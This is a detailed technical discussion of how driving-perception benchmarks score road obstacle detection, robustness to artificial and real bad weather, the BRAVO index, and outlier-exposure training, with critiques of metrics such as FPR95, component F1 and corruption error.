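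$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP(\tau)}{2\,TP(\tau) + FN(\tau) + FP(\tau)}$$

The benchmark averages $F_1$ over eleven values of the threshold $\tau$, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. If a detector marks one third of a crate and nothing else, the marked region never counts as a false alarm, because its PPV is 1. The crate counts as found at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 and as missed at the other nine.

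In the six-obstacle example, the detector that finds only the large one has an F1 of 2/(2 + 5), or 29%, even if it outlines that obstacle perfectly. A detector that finds only the five small ones has an F1 of 91% and a pixel recall of 5%. Neither way of counting measures danger, because a brick that looks small in the image may be far away, which gives the car time to brake, or it may be directly ahead.

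### Second in one ranking and last in another

A 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues lists results for 16 methods on LostAndFound-NoKnown. These four show how much the ranking depends on the measure. UEM adds a separate module for unknown objects to a finished segmentation model.

| Method | AP (rank) | FPR95 (rank) | Component F1 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 85.07 (1) | 4.46 (5) | 44.41 (9) |
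| LR | 83.70 (2) | 100.00 (16) | 72.60 (1) |
| UEM | 81.04 (4) | 1.45 (1) | 46.54 (7) |
| RbA | 79.25 (7) | 22.57 (12) | 59.31 (2) |

LR has the best F1 in the table but an FPR95 of 100. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced LR, explains why. LR starts with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a foundation model that outlines whatever lies at a given point of the image. LR prompts SAM with an even grid of points, then checks whether each segment looks more like known obstacles or more like open road. If a small obstacle lies between the grid points, SAM may produce no segment for it, and LR treats it as road by default.

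According to the LR paper, this happens to more than 5% of the obstacles on LostAndFound-NoKnown, so FPR95 "fails". The missed obstacles share the lowest possible score with the open road, so no threshold can catch them without also flagging the road. Reaching 95% recall therefore requires flagging every pixel, which makes the false positive rate 100%. The LR paper prints a dash for FPR95, while the survey, by three of the same researchers, prints the number that the formula gives.

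Strictly, the formula implies that LR loses more than 5% of the obstacle *pixels*. An AP of 83.7 puts the upper limit at about 16%, because obstacle pixels with the lowest score add almost nothing to the area under the curve. This assumes that the area is summed in steps, as is usual. The share of obstacles lost may well be higher than the share of pixels, since the lost obstacles tend to be small.

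So the 100 means that LR can't catch 95% of the obstacle pixels on LostAndFound-NoKnown at any usable threshold, which a buyer would want to know. It doesn't mean that LR raises many false alarms, since its average PPV of 95.9 is the best in the survey's table and its FPR95 on the obstacle track is 0.20. The highest recall LR can reach, with the false positive rate at that recall, would be more informative than either 100 or a dash.

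LR is an extreme case of a fairly common problem. When a method gives a small share of the unknown pixels very low scores, its FPR95 can rise sharply while its AP hardly changes. On the 30 validation images of the obstacle track, Chan and colleagues measured an AP of 90.4 and an FPR95 of 98.9 for road inpainting, a method that erases patches of road, fills them in again and looks for differences. Its component F1 of 61.6 was almost the best. *Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) lists an AP of 76.3 and an FPR95 of 93.9 for one version of EAM on the anomaly track.

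Component F1 scores are not always comparable between papers. For Maximized Entropy, a detector trained to be uncertain about stand-in unknown objects, Chan and colleagues' 2021 paper reports an F1 of 55.0 on LostAndFound-NoKnown, and the survey reports 49.92. AP, FPR95, sIoU and PPV are identical in the two papers, apart from rounding. The obstacle track shows the same pattern, with F1 scores of 54.2 and 48.51. The calculation of F1 presumably changed between the two papers, so a new method's F1 should not be compared with a figure from the 2021 paper.

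### The road or the whole frame

Scoring only the road, as the obstacle track and LostAndFound-NoKnown do, has two advantages. Obstacles on the road are the ones the car might hit, and annotators don't need to decide whether every object on the pavement is familiar.

Shoeb and colleagues object in their survey that a car has no labelled road region and has to get one from another network, which can make mistakes. With a perfect region, the task shrinks to separating road from anything that isn't road, and some methods, such as LR, are built around that assumption. A deer on the verge is also outside the scored region until it steps onto the road.

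de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, measured what road-only scoring can hide. They ran PixOOD with small versions of two foundation models, DINOv2 and DINOv3, on 1,203 LostAndFound images. They scored each version once on the road region and once on the full frame, on the grounds that a deployed system processes the whole image and that false alarms anywhere in it could trigger a response.

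| Version of PixOOD | AP, road region | AP, full frame | FPR95, road region | FPR95, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.46 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 70.49 |
| DINOv3 | 78.86 | 0.31 | 14.61 | 62.11 |

An AP of 0.20 is hardly better than guessing, which would score about 0.12 on the full frame. The rise in FPR95 is easier to interpret because all the labelled obstacles are on the road. The threshold that catches 95% of their pixels is therefore the same under both protocols, and the extra false alarms must come from off the road. Based on the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues give for the dataset, the DINOv2 version flags about 83% of the pixels outside the road region at that threshold.

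However, this test can count correct detections as false alarms. De Martino and colleagues chose LostAndFound because, they write, it has complete pixel-level labels for all objects, but Pinggera and colleagues labelled only the free road and the obstacles on it. Once a tester removes the "ignore" label, everything else counts as familiar by default. That includes any rubbish bin or trailer at the roadside, even though Cityscapes has no scored class for either.

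Obstacles fill only about 0.12% of the frame, so even a few unlabelled unknown objects with high scores, such as bins and trailers, could lower AP sharply. These objects can't explain the FPR95, because they don't fill 83% of a street scene. The near-zero AP therefore doesn't reliably show how badly PixOOD performs, but the FPR95 is good evidence that it raises very many false alarms off the road.

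Other results suggest that full-frame scoring lowers AP, but not necessarily to a very low level. Chan and colleagues measured an AP of 44.3 for Maximized Entropy on the LostAndFound images relabelled for Fishyscapes, where ambiguous regions are not scored, compared with 77.9 on the road region of LostAndFound-NoKnown. SynBoost, which compares the image with a reconstruction of it, reached 64.9 and 81.8 respectively. The two sets of images differ, so only large differences in AP mean much. De Martino and colleagues trained PixOOD on railway scenes and tested it on full frames with artificial obstacles inserted. At the highest resolution, its AP was 43.62 with DINOv2 and 56.75 with DINOv3, and its FPR95 was about 30 with both.

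An alarm on a house front is harmless if the car's planner discards alarms outside the drivable area. Road-only scores are meaningful for such a car, provided that testers run the detector with the road region the car itself computes. But if the car slows down for any large flagged area, PixOOD at this threshold would be useless in a city.

### Deleting small regions

A detector that scores pixels one at a time tends to mark tiny regions scattered across the road. Before counting components, SegmentMeIfYouCan by default deletes every predicted region smaller than 50 pixels in the obstacle track, or 500 in the anomaly track. Any team could easily add this step, so applying it to everyone keeps the comparison from depending on which teams did.

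Chan and colleagues published the component results with and without the filter. On LostAndFound-NoKnown it reverses the order of the three best methods:

| Method | F1 with the filter | F1 without it | False alarms with the filter | False alarms without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | 56.9 | 25.2 | 646 | 4,852 |
| Maximized Entropy | 55.0 | 32.7 | 598 | 2,813 |
| SynBoost | 53.0 | 47.7 | 230 | 535 |

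(The false alarms are for an overlap threshold of 0.5.) SynBoost gains little from having specks removed because it leaves few. Road inpainting leaves thousands, and removing them moves it from third place to first.

In their survey, Shoeb and colleagues object to the filter for two reasons. First, it reduces the penalty for fragmented output, and the table supports this. Second, it deletes correct detections of small objects, which are among the main reasons for working at the level of pixels. Chan and colleagues say they based the limits on the smallest labelled components, but the smallest obstacle in the obstacle track has 18 pixels and the smallest object in the anomaly track has 122. The filter would delete even a perfect detection of either.

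The 50-pixel filter had little effect on the older methods, which mostly missed the tiny obstacles anyway. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, Maximized Entropy missed 781 of the 1,709 obstacles with the filter and 778 without it. On the relabelled Fishyscapes images, where the 500-pixel limit presumably applied, SynBoost missed 107 of 165 objects with the filter and 97 without it. The filter would discard more correct detections as detectors got better at finding small objects, so a filter that did little harm in 2021 could lower a better method's score now. Teams can avoid it by submitting their own finished regions, which Chan and colleagues encourage, but the comparison then also depends on each team's clean-up software.

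### One pool of pixels, or one score per image

A tester can calculate AP for each image and average the results, or pool the pixels of all images and calculate it once. Shoeb and colleagues pool them in their survey so that variation between individual images affects the result less.

Pooling the pixels of all images, instead of averaging per-image scores, can halve AP. Suppose a detector gives obstacle pixels 0.6 and road pixels 0.3 on a daytime image, and 0.9 and 0.7 on a snowy image of the same size with as many obstacle pixels. The ranking within each image is perfect, so the average AP is 100. When the pixels are pooled, all the snowy road ranks above the daytime obstacles, so AP falls to about 50 and FPR95 is 50%. The pooled score reflects a problem that a car with one fixed threshold would have, since any threshold low enough to detect the daytime obstacles also flags the whole road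 in snow.

Averaging per image also excludes images without obstacles, because recall is undefined on them. This is a drawback because every alarm on such images is false, and most driving scenes look like them.

In a pooled score, images with large obstacles supply most of the obstacle pixels, and a handful of bad images can supply most of the false alarms. The score doesn't show which images those were. Chan and colleagues address this by also scoring the obstacle track separately for nine types of scene, including gravel, wet road in low sun, night and snowstorm. No method performed consistently across them. A pooled score and a breakdown by scene are more useful together than either is alone.

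### Choosing the threshold with the answers in hand

AP needs no threshold, but counting components does, because the detector must first commit to regions. For teams that submit only pixel scores, the benchmark picks the threshold $\delta^*$ that gives the best balance of precision and recall on the test pixels:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}(\delta) \cdot \text{recall}(\delta)}{\text{precision}(\delta) + \text{recall}(\delta)}$$

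Setting the threshold to $\delta^*$ treats all methods alike and doesn't penalize them for a badly chosen threshold. Chan and colleagues varied the threshold for six methods and found that $\delta^*$ gave a component F1 close to the best possible. The largest shortfall was 4.1 points, for maximum softmax on the obstacle track.

The drawback is that computing $\delta^*$ requires the test labels, which nobody has on the road, so the published F1 is close to the best the detector could do with ideal tuning. Shoeb and colleagues add in their survey that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds, which current measures don't reveal. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, make a similar complaint about novelty detection in general and propose a measure that penalises poor separation between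 familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Ackermann and Sakaridis tried to measure this sensitivity. In one of their example images, Maximized Entropy has an AP of 95.5 even though it assigns high scores to large areas with nothing unusual in them. Their Maximal Detection Margin is the length of the longest unbroken range of thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1, over which F1 stays above a chosen level. On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web photographs, Maximized Entropy has an AP of 79.7, compared with 70.9 for their own method, Maskomaly. But Maskomaly keeps its F1 above 60% over 67% of the threshold range, compared with 25% for Maximized Entropy.

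A wide margin would make it easier to set a threshold without test labels, but a developer can easily inflate the margin by stretching the scores around the useful threshold. This keeps the pixels in the same order, so AP and FPR95 don't change. A sounder test would require each team to fix its threshold on separate data before seeing the test images. LR comes close to this because it flags any segment that resembles its reference obstacles more than its reference road. This makes its lead in F1 more impressive, since the default procedure used the test labels to choose its competitors' thresholds.

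FPR95 depends on the test labels too. To find the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels, a tester needs labels showing which pixels those are. A threshold that a developer sets on one collection of objects may not catch 95% of the unknown pixels in another.

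## How is performance in bad weather and with failing sensors scored?

Datasets of unknown objects test whether a detector notices something new, while tests for snow, darkness or a dead camera measure how many familiar objects, mostly cars and pedestrians, the perception system still finds. Filming and labelling the same streets in every condition is slow, so many tests use existing labelled recordings degraded with software. The labels stay valid because darkening a picture, for example, doesn't move the cars in it. Researchers call each kind of degradation a corruption.

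### Degrading a dataset step by step

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduces RoboBEV, a test of this kind. It tests models that merge the views from all of a car's cameras into one map seen from above, the bird's eye view (BEV).

They started with the validation images of nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded with six cameras and a lidar. Software then applied eight corruptions to each image at three levels of severity. That makes 24 altered copies of each of 36,114 images, or 866,736 in total. The tested models have trained on unaltered nuScenes images, and they run on every copy without further training. Because only the filter differs between copies, any fall in the score must come from the filter. (Tests of whole driving systems sometimes change one condition at a time for the same reason.)

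The Bright, Dark, Fog and Snow corruptions imitate light and weather. Motion Blur and Colour Quantisation, which leaves fewer shades of each colour, imitate faults inside the camera. Camera Crash switches off two, four or five of the six cameras, and Frame Lost drops images at random with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6.

Xie and colleagues chose severities that lowered the models' performance without destroying it. For Dark, these are scale factors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Such numbers are image-processing settings with no physical unit, so if a manufacturer's ODD ends at a visibility of 100 metres, nobody can say whether "hard" fog in RoboBEV lies inside it. "Clean" also means only that an image is unaltered. The nuScenes validation set includes real night and rain scenes, so some of the artificial snow is added to images that were already dark or wet.

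RoboBEV uses the standard nuScenes detection score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[\,5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1, E_k)\big)\Big]$$

Half of the score is mAP, the average precision for finding objects, averaged over the classes. The other half comes from five average errors $E_k$ in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes (such as whether a car is parked) of the objects the model found.

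### Corruption error and resilience

RoboBEV condenses the 24 results into two summary measures. For corruption $i$ at severity $l$, the corruption error (CE) compares what a model lacks of a perfect score with what a baseline model lacks:

$$\text{CE}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{NDS}_{i,l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{NDS}^{\text{baseline}}_{i,l})}$$

The baseline is DETR3D, an early BEV detector, whose corruption error is 100% by definition. Lower is better. The resilience rate (RR) compares a model with itself and gives the share of its clean score that it keeps:

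$$\text{RR}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\text{NDS}_{i,l}}{3\,\text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose snow lowers model A's score from 0.50 to 0.30 and model B's from 0.40 to 0.28. Model A keeps 60% of its clean score and model B keeps 70%, so B is more resilient, but A has the higher score in snow. If the baseline scores 0.25 in snow, A's corruption error is 0.70/0.75, or 93%, and B's is 0.72/0.75, or 96%.

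Someone choosing a model for a snowy city needs the corruption error or the score in snow. Resilience measures how much of its clean performance a model keeps in snow, and therefore how far a good clean result can mislead, but it is a poor guide to which model to install. The camera model with the highest mean resilience in RoboBEV, 76.9%, had little performance to lose because its clean NDS is only 0.26. Its mean corruption error is 114%.

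The two measures also disagree about good models:

| Model | Clean NDS | Mean corruption error (%) | Mean resilience (%) | Corruption error in Dark (%) | Corruption error in Snow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (baseline) | 0.422 | 100.0 | 70.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BEVFormer (base) | 0.517 | 98.0 | 60.4 | 103.8 | 100.7 |
| PolarFormer (r101) | 0.460 | 96.1 | 70.9 | 103.2 | 95.2 |
| SOLOFusion (fusion) | 0.538 | 92.9 | 64.5 | 102.2 | 106.6 |

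BEVFormer has a slightly higher average score than DETR3D on corrupted images (0.313 against 0.299), even though it loses far more of the score it gets on clean images.

The last two columns are more worrying, because all three rivals beat DETR3D on mean corruption error but do worse than it in the dark. SOLOFusion, which combines many past frames, has the lowest mean corruption error in the benchmark but is clearly worse than DETR3D in snow. Its lead comes mostly from its results on dropped cameras, lost frames, blur and coarse colours. An operator who needs a model for winter nights would therefore choose the wrong one by relying on the mean.

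The choice of baseline also matters a little. The baseline, DETR3D, handles bright images well and snow badly, so its error is smaller in Bright. A point of NDS gained in Bright therefore improves a model's mean corruption error by about a third more than a point gained in Snow, and a different baseline could reverse a close ranking.

### When a whole sensor fails

RoboBEV also tests models that combine cameras with lidar. One such model, BEVFusion, had an NDS of 0.714 with both sensors working and 0.680 with every camera pixel set to zero. The models' scores fell to zero without any lidar points, so Xie and colleagues kept the points in a 90-degree wedge in front of the car. With only this wedge of lidar, BEVFusion scored 0.334, below the 0.412 of a version trained on cameras alone. Training with both sensors had evidently made the model depend on the lidar.

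The NDS of 0.334 also overstates how well BEVFusion performed. Its mAP fell from 0.685 to 0.079, and the remaining 0.079 contributes only 0.04 to the NDS. The other 0.29 comes from how accurately it estimated properties such as size and speed for the few objects it still found. The mAP is a much better measure of the danger when a car has lost most of its lidar.

Robo3D is a corruption benchmark for lidar models that covers bad weather and sensor faults. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition based on the same idea, with 140 registered teams and five tracks covering the detection of objects, maps, occupied space and depth. The organisers used 18 camera corruptions and three partial lidar failures: missing points, missing beams and a restricted field of view. To keep the comparison fair, they banned training on corruptions similar to those in the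 test.

In the camera-only detection track, the BEVFormer baseline had an NDS of 22.8 out of 100. The winning team, DeepVision, reached 52.1 and the runner-up, Ponyville, 50.2. More than half of DeepVision's lead comes from a single corruption, zoom blur, where it scored 37.1 and Ponyville 18.8. Kong and colleagues attribute zoom blur to rapid changes of focal length. Cameras on cars normally have a fixed focal length, although fast forward motion can smear an image in a similar way. On the five corruptions that imitate light and weather, the two teams were nearly tied, averaging 50.7 and 50.2.

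### Artificial weather and real weather

These tests are useful for driving only if a model that copes with artificial snow also copes with real snow. Researchers usually check this with ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which contains labelled street images taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, along with images of the same places in clear conditions.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made the most direct comparison. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and tested them on real images from ACDC and on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions at medium severity. They computed each model's mean IoU over the classes (mIoU), then measured the correlation between the artificial and real results, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

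| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather, although they also report the weak results for fog and night as gaps. Their conclusion is too strong for fog, where a correlation of 0.349 means that the artificial scores account for about 12% of the variation in the real ones. The night result is less damning than it looks, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter and so provides little evidence about a corruption that darkens them, like RoboBEV's Dark.

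The trouble with fog likely comes from how it is simulated. Real fog hides a distant car more than a near one, and physically based simulators calculate this effect from the depth of the scene. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts these simulators with common corruption benchmarks, whose fog is a general image transformation for stress-testing models. Both kinds of fog are still in use. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark for driving models that also process language, uses an image library's presets for camera fog and a parameter tied to visibility for lidar fog.

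Even the high correlations may have little to do with weather. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and a generally stronger model will tend to score higher on any set of street images, real or artificial. Results from the BRAVO challenge, a 2024 competition for segmentation models, support this suspicion. In *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024), results on images with artificial raindrops have a correlation of 0.80 with results in real rain, but 0.88 with results in real fog. The correlation with results in real rain is higher, at 0.94, for images that have no added weather but have random backgrounds in place of the road and pavement.

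Artificial corruptions can probably separate strong models from weak ones. To show that they also measure resistance to a particular kind of weather, a study would have to correlate each model's drop from its clean score under the artificial corruption with its drop in the real weather.

There is less evidence for object detectors, which RoboBEV tests. In one of two checks on their corruptions, Xie and colleagues compared the distribution of pixel values in artificially corrupted images with that in real ones and found similar trends. But they also report that Motion Blur hardly changes this distribution and still harms performance a lot, while Bright and Fog shift it visibly and do the least harm. A matching distribution is therefore weak evidence that a corruption affects a model as real weather would. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, acknowledges that even if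 its artificial rain and snow look like real weather, this doesn't show that models would rank the same in real weather.

In a second and better check, Xie and colleagues trained a detector called FCOS3D on daytime images only and tested it on real night scenes, then repeated this with corrupted images added to the training. The NDS at night rose from 0.085 to 0.125, a 46% improvement that they count as validation. But the detector scored 0.387 by day, so the corrupted images closed only about 13% of the gap between day and night. In real rain they closed about 15% of a much smaller gap. With similar training, DETR3D recovered 58% of its lost performance on RoboBEV's artificial Dark and 83% on its artificial Snow. The detectors and training sets differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but training on corrupted images apparently helps a model much more with artificial corruptions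 than with real night scenes. This is a good reason for RoboDrive's ban, and Xie and colleagues likewise ask that nobody train on RoboBEV's corruptions before testing on them.

Encouragingly, three lidar papers show that artificial weather is useful for training, though this is easier to achieve than ranking other people's models correctly. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) trained detectors with artificial weather and tested them unchanged in real rain, sleet, fog, snow and overcast conditions. Its new method beat an earlier one, L4DR, by 2.7 points of AP in one training set-up and 3.6 in another. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), adding artificial snow to the training data improved detection in real Canadian snow, most of all when combined with real snow scans. *WILD SAM* (2026) also got better results from training on simulated and real weather together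 than on simulation alone.

A large real test set would make much of this argument unnecessary, but existing ones are still small. Foggy Driving, one of the sets researchers use for real fog, has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### BRAVO, one index for two abilities

The BRAVO challenge of 2024 put bad weather and unknown objects into the same test. Valeo's research laboratory organised it for a workshop on uncertainty in computer vision, and it drew nearly 100 submissions. Vu and colleagues assembled the images from six subsets:

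| Subset | Images | Tests labelling of familiar pixels | Tests detection of unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real fog, night, rain and snow | Yes | No |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Real scenes with unknown objects | No | Yes |
| Synrain | 500 Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops on the lens | Yes | No |
| Synobjs | 656 Cityscapes images with inserted objects of 26 classes | Yes | Yes |
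| Synflare | 308 Cityscapes images with artificial light flares | Yes | No |
| Out-of-context | 329 Cityscapes images with random backgrounds for road and pavement | Yes | No |

In the first track, teams could train only on Cityscapes. The second track allowed any mix of seven named datasets, two of them computer-generated. (Neither rule stopped teams from starting with a foundation model pretrained on far more images, and researchers disagree about whether that is fair.)

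For every pixel, a team submitted a class and a confidence value. The semantic score $S$ is the harmonic mean of six measures on familiar pixels. One is mIoU, and the other five ask whether the confidence is high where the class is right and low where it is wrong. The OOD score $O$ is the harmonic mean of AUROC, AP and one minus FPR95 for unknown objects, with low confidence serving as the alarm. The BRAVO index combines the two scores in the same way:

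$$\text{BRAVO} = \frac{2\,S\,O}{S+O}$$

A harmonic mean penalizes a large gap between two scores. PhyFea, an entry in the first track, had the second-highest semantic score of the four teams, 66.3, but an OOD score of only 22.5. The ordinary average of the two is 44.4, but its index was 33.6. One more point of OOD score would have raised the index almost nine times as much as one more semantic point.

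*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) describes the winner of the first track. The team attached a simple decoder to the foundation model DINOv2 and trained the whole network on Cityscapes. Its index was 77.9, compared with 61.2 for the runner-up, a version of PixOOD, and 61.1 for an ensemble.

Across all submissions, the semantic and OOD scores were uncorrelated (R = −0.05). This fits the distinction between perceiving correctly and reporting novelty, but it may not hold for segmentation models in general, because the submissions came from people trying to win a competition and many were variants of the same design. A design choice can also trade one ability for the other. Changing the network that produces the classes in PixOOD raised its semantic score from 46.1 to 58.7 but lowered its score for unknown objects from 83.5 to 64.0.

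Vu and colleagues were most surprised that more training datasets didn't help. The best index in the second track was 62.6, well below the winner of the first. But the first track's winning team doesn't appear in the second track's results, so this gap partly reflects different teams. Two teams entered both tracks. The ensemble fell from 61.1 to 58.8. PixOOD's best entry fell from 61.2 to 60.8, but its design had changed between the tracks. The version used in the second track had scored 59.4 in the first, so the same version gained 1.4 points with more data. Its semantic score rose by 6.2, while its OOD score fell by 10.8. It had also trained on smaller image crops, so the extra data may not fully explain these changes. For these two teams, extra data made little difference to the index, although it may have changed the component scores considerably.

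The 2025 edition of the BRAVO Challenge kept the six subsets and added a third track for models trained only on synthetic images. Its page (UNCV Workshop, *BRAVO Challenge*, 2025) lists rules and deadlines but no results. The workshop's call for its September 2026 meeting doesn't mention the challenge.

An index can hide a model's strengths, as one of the less successful versions that Kerssies and colleagues tried shows. It used a more elaborate decoder, Mask2Former, on the largest DINOv2. Of all their versions, it labelled familiar pixels most accurately (mIoU 78.2) and was best at finding unknown objects (OOD score 92.1). But its index was only 64.5, because its confidence values were a poor guide to which familiar pixels it had mislabelled. Whether it deserved to finish 13 points behind depends on whether the rest of the car would use those values.

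The semantic score can also penalize accurate models. One of its six measures is the AP for finding the model's own mistakes. AP tends to be lower when positives are rare, and the positives here are mistakes, so a model that makes fewer of them is at a disadvantage. Kerssies and colleagues suspect this effect in their results. With the simple decoder, mIoU rose from 66.5 for the smallest DINOv2 to 77.6 for the largest, but the AP for mistakes fell from 45.1 to 39.3. The semantic score rose only from 69.1 to 70.0.

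The challenge's most relevant result for bad weather is the score on ACDC, which uses real images. The winner scored 67.3 on it. The same model with a coarser image grid scored 69.4, although its index was slightly lower. The smallest DINOv2 version scored 66.9, although its index was eight points below the winner's.

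## What may the competing methods have seen and used?

On the obstacle track, the six methods with the highest AP in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues all trained on objects that stood in for unknown ones. PixOOD, which did not, ranks seventh there but first on LostAndFound-NoKnown. It gets a different kind of help from the foundation model DINOv2. Some of its rivals need a network too large to run in a car in real time. Because of such differences, a ranking partly measures the resources each team had, and a higher score doesn't show that a team had the better idea.

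### Training on stand-in unknowns

Outlier exposure trains a detector with examples of what it should flag. Most teams take these from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines for 80 classes of object. In *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) cut objects out of COCO, pasted them into Cityscapes training images and labelled their pixels as unknown. An earlier method, Maximized Entropy, used whole COCO photographs. Tian and colleagues argue that using whole photographs makes training unstable and can harm the labelling of familiar classes, since the unknown objects appear without a street around them.

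The training then needs a loss, a penalty that the network learns to keep small. Tian and colleagues base part of theirs on the free energy of a pixel, which they compute from its raw scores $z_k$ for the known classes:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy is low if at least one known class has a high score. The loss penalises familiar pixels with an energy above a limit $m_{\text{in}}$ and pasted pixels with an energy below a limit $m_{\text{out}}$:

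$$\ell_{\text{familiar}} = \max(0,\; E - m_{\text{in}})^2 \qquad \ell_{\text{pasted}} = \max(0,\; m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$$

Suppose the energy limits are −9 for known classes and −4 for pasted objects, and a pixel has raw scores of 10 for road and 0 for two other classes. Its energy is about −10. The penalty is zero if the pixel really is road, but 36 if it belongs to a pasted sofa, in which case training pushes the scores down. Once all three scores are 1, the energy is about −2.1 and the penalty is zero. After training, the energy serves as the novelty score.

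Other methods use similar training objectives. RbA lowers the scores of all known classes on pasted objects, and Maximized Entropy spreads the probability evenly over those classes. Hölle and colleagues leave the segmentation network unchanged and train a small classifier on its internal features to distinguish familiar pixels from pasted ones.

Shoeb and colleagues list RbA with and without exposure. They also ran their own experiment, in which they put a simple decoder on DINOv2 and used the entropy of the class probabilities as the novelty score:

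| Detector | Test | AP without exposure | AP with it | FPR95 without exposure | FPR95 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Obstacle track | 87.85 | 95.12 | 3.33 | 0.08 |
| Entropy on DINOv2 | Obstacle track | 42.73 | 81.51 | 4.27 | 0.99 |
| Entropy on DINOv2 | LostAndFound-NoKnown | 36.87 | 85.42 | 14.86 | 1.15 |

With exposure, RbA's gain in AP looks modest, but its FPR95 falls sharply. At the FPR95 threshold, the share of flagged pixels that belong to obstacles rises from about 8% to about 78%.

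(The survey prints the same 42.73 for another novelty score on the same network, the largest raw class score, although the two differ by 23 points on LostAndFound. One of them may be a copying error. The gain on LostAndFound is larger still, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

The 85.42 in the last row slightly exceeds PixOOD's 85.07, the best AP in the survey's main comparison on that dataset. So one of the oldest novelty scores, given a foundation model and some COCO objects, matches the best specialised method. But exposure does not guarantee a high AP, since Tian and colleagues' method reaches only 4.98 on the obstacle track.

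Exposure can also make a network worse at segmenting familiar classes. In the DINOv2 experiment, the network's mIoU on familiar Cityscapes classes fell by about 2 points from 83. Shoeb and colleagues consider this highly undesirable, because a car encounters familiar objects far more often than unknown ones. A team can avoid the loss by freezing the segmentation network, as Hölle and colleagues do, or limit it by retraining only the last block, as Tian and colleagues do. Fishyscapes lists each method's mIoU on Cityscapes next to its detection scores. The published results of SegmentMeIfYouCan omit this figure, so readers can't see whether a method's better detection came with worse segmentation of familiar classes.

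The choice of stand-in objects matters too. In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make 10,230 street scenes containing 93 types of unknown objects, placed at a plausible size and position. Training RbA on these scenes instead of its original data raised its AP on RoadAnomaly, the set of 60 web photographs, from 78.27 to 81.32. This gain of 3.05 points is larger than the 1.9 points between first and fourth place on the obstacle track. The new scenes also included new streets and weather, so the objects may not account for the whole gain.

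### Is an exposed object still unknown?

Blum and colleagues raised the main objection to outlier exposure in 2019. If the familiar data and the test's unknown objects are both public, a benchmark can't show whether a detector separates familiar things from everything else or has only learned to separate them from those particular objects. They call the second case overfitting, and such a detector would be of little use when a different unfamiliar object appears on the road.

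COCO has labels for all twelve classes in Fishyscapes Static: aeroplanes, birds, boats, bottles, cats, chairs, cows, dogs, horses, sheep, sofas and television monitors. Tian and colleagues state that the anomalies in their training data don't overlap with those in the tests, but on this dataset that can be true only if they removed all twelve classes from COCO. The usual filter instead removes objects that belong to a known Cityscapes class. The tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan overlap less with COCO, which has classes for their elephants and teddy bears but not for their pianos, sleighs or tree stumps.

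ClimaOoD has a more direct overlap. Liu and colleagues selected its 1,200 test images from the 10,230 training images. Unless a team removes them before training, it will test its detector on pictures the detector has already seen, and even then the 93 types of object are the same. (RoadAnomaly is a separate dataset, so this doesn't affect RbA's gain there.)

Image classification offers the best evidence of how much resemblance matters. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares about 40 methods for telling whether a photograph belongs to any class the classifier knows. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the original form of outlier exposure had an AUROC of 88.3% on the group of unknown images that resemble the familiar ones, compared with 81.1% for the best method without outlier data. One dataset in that group is similar to the images used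 for exposure. On the other group, which contains digits, textures and scenery, exposure reached 81.4% and the best method without it reached 88.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test resembles it.

A good reply to Blum and colleagues is that carmakers can use exposure too, by training on every stray object they have recorded, and they have good reason to. A benchmark that bans this would rank detectors under a restriction that no vehicle on the road faces. Shoeb and colleagues also mention that exposure may teach a general notion of "objectness" instead of a list of objects, though they worry about overfitting to the list.

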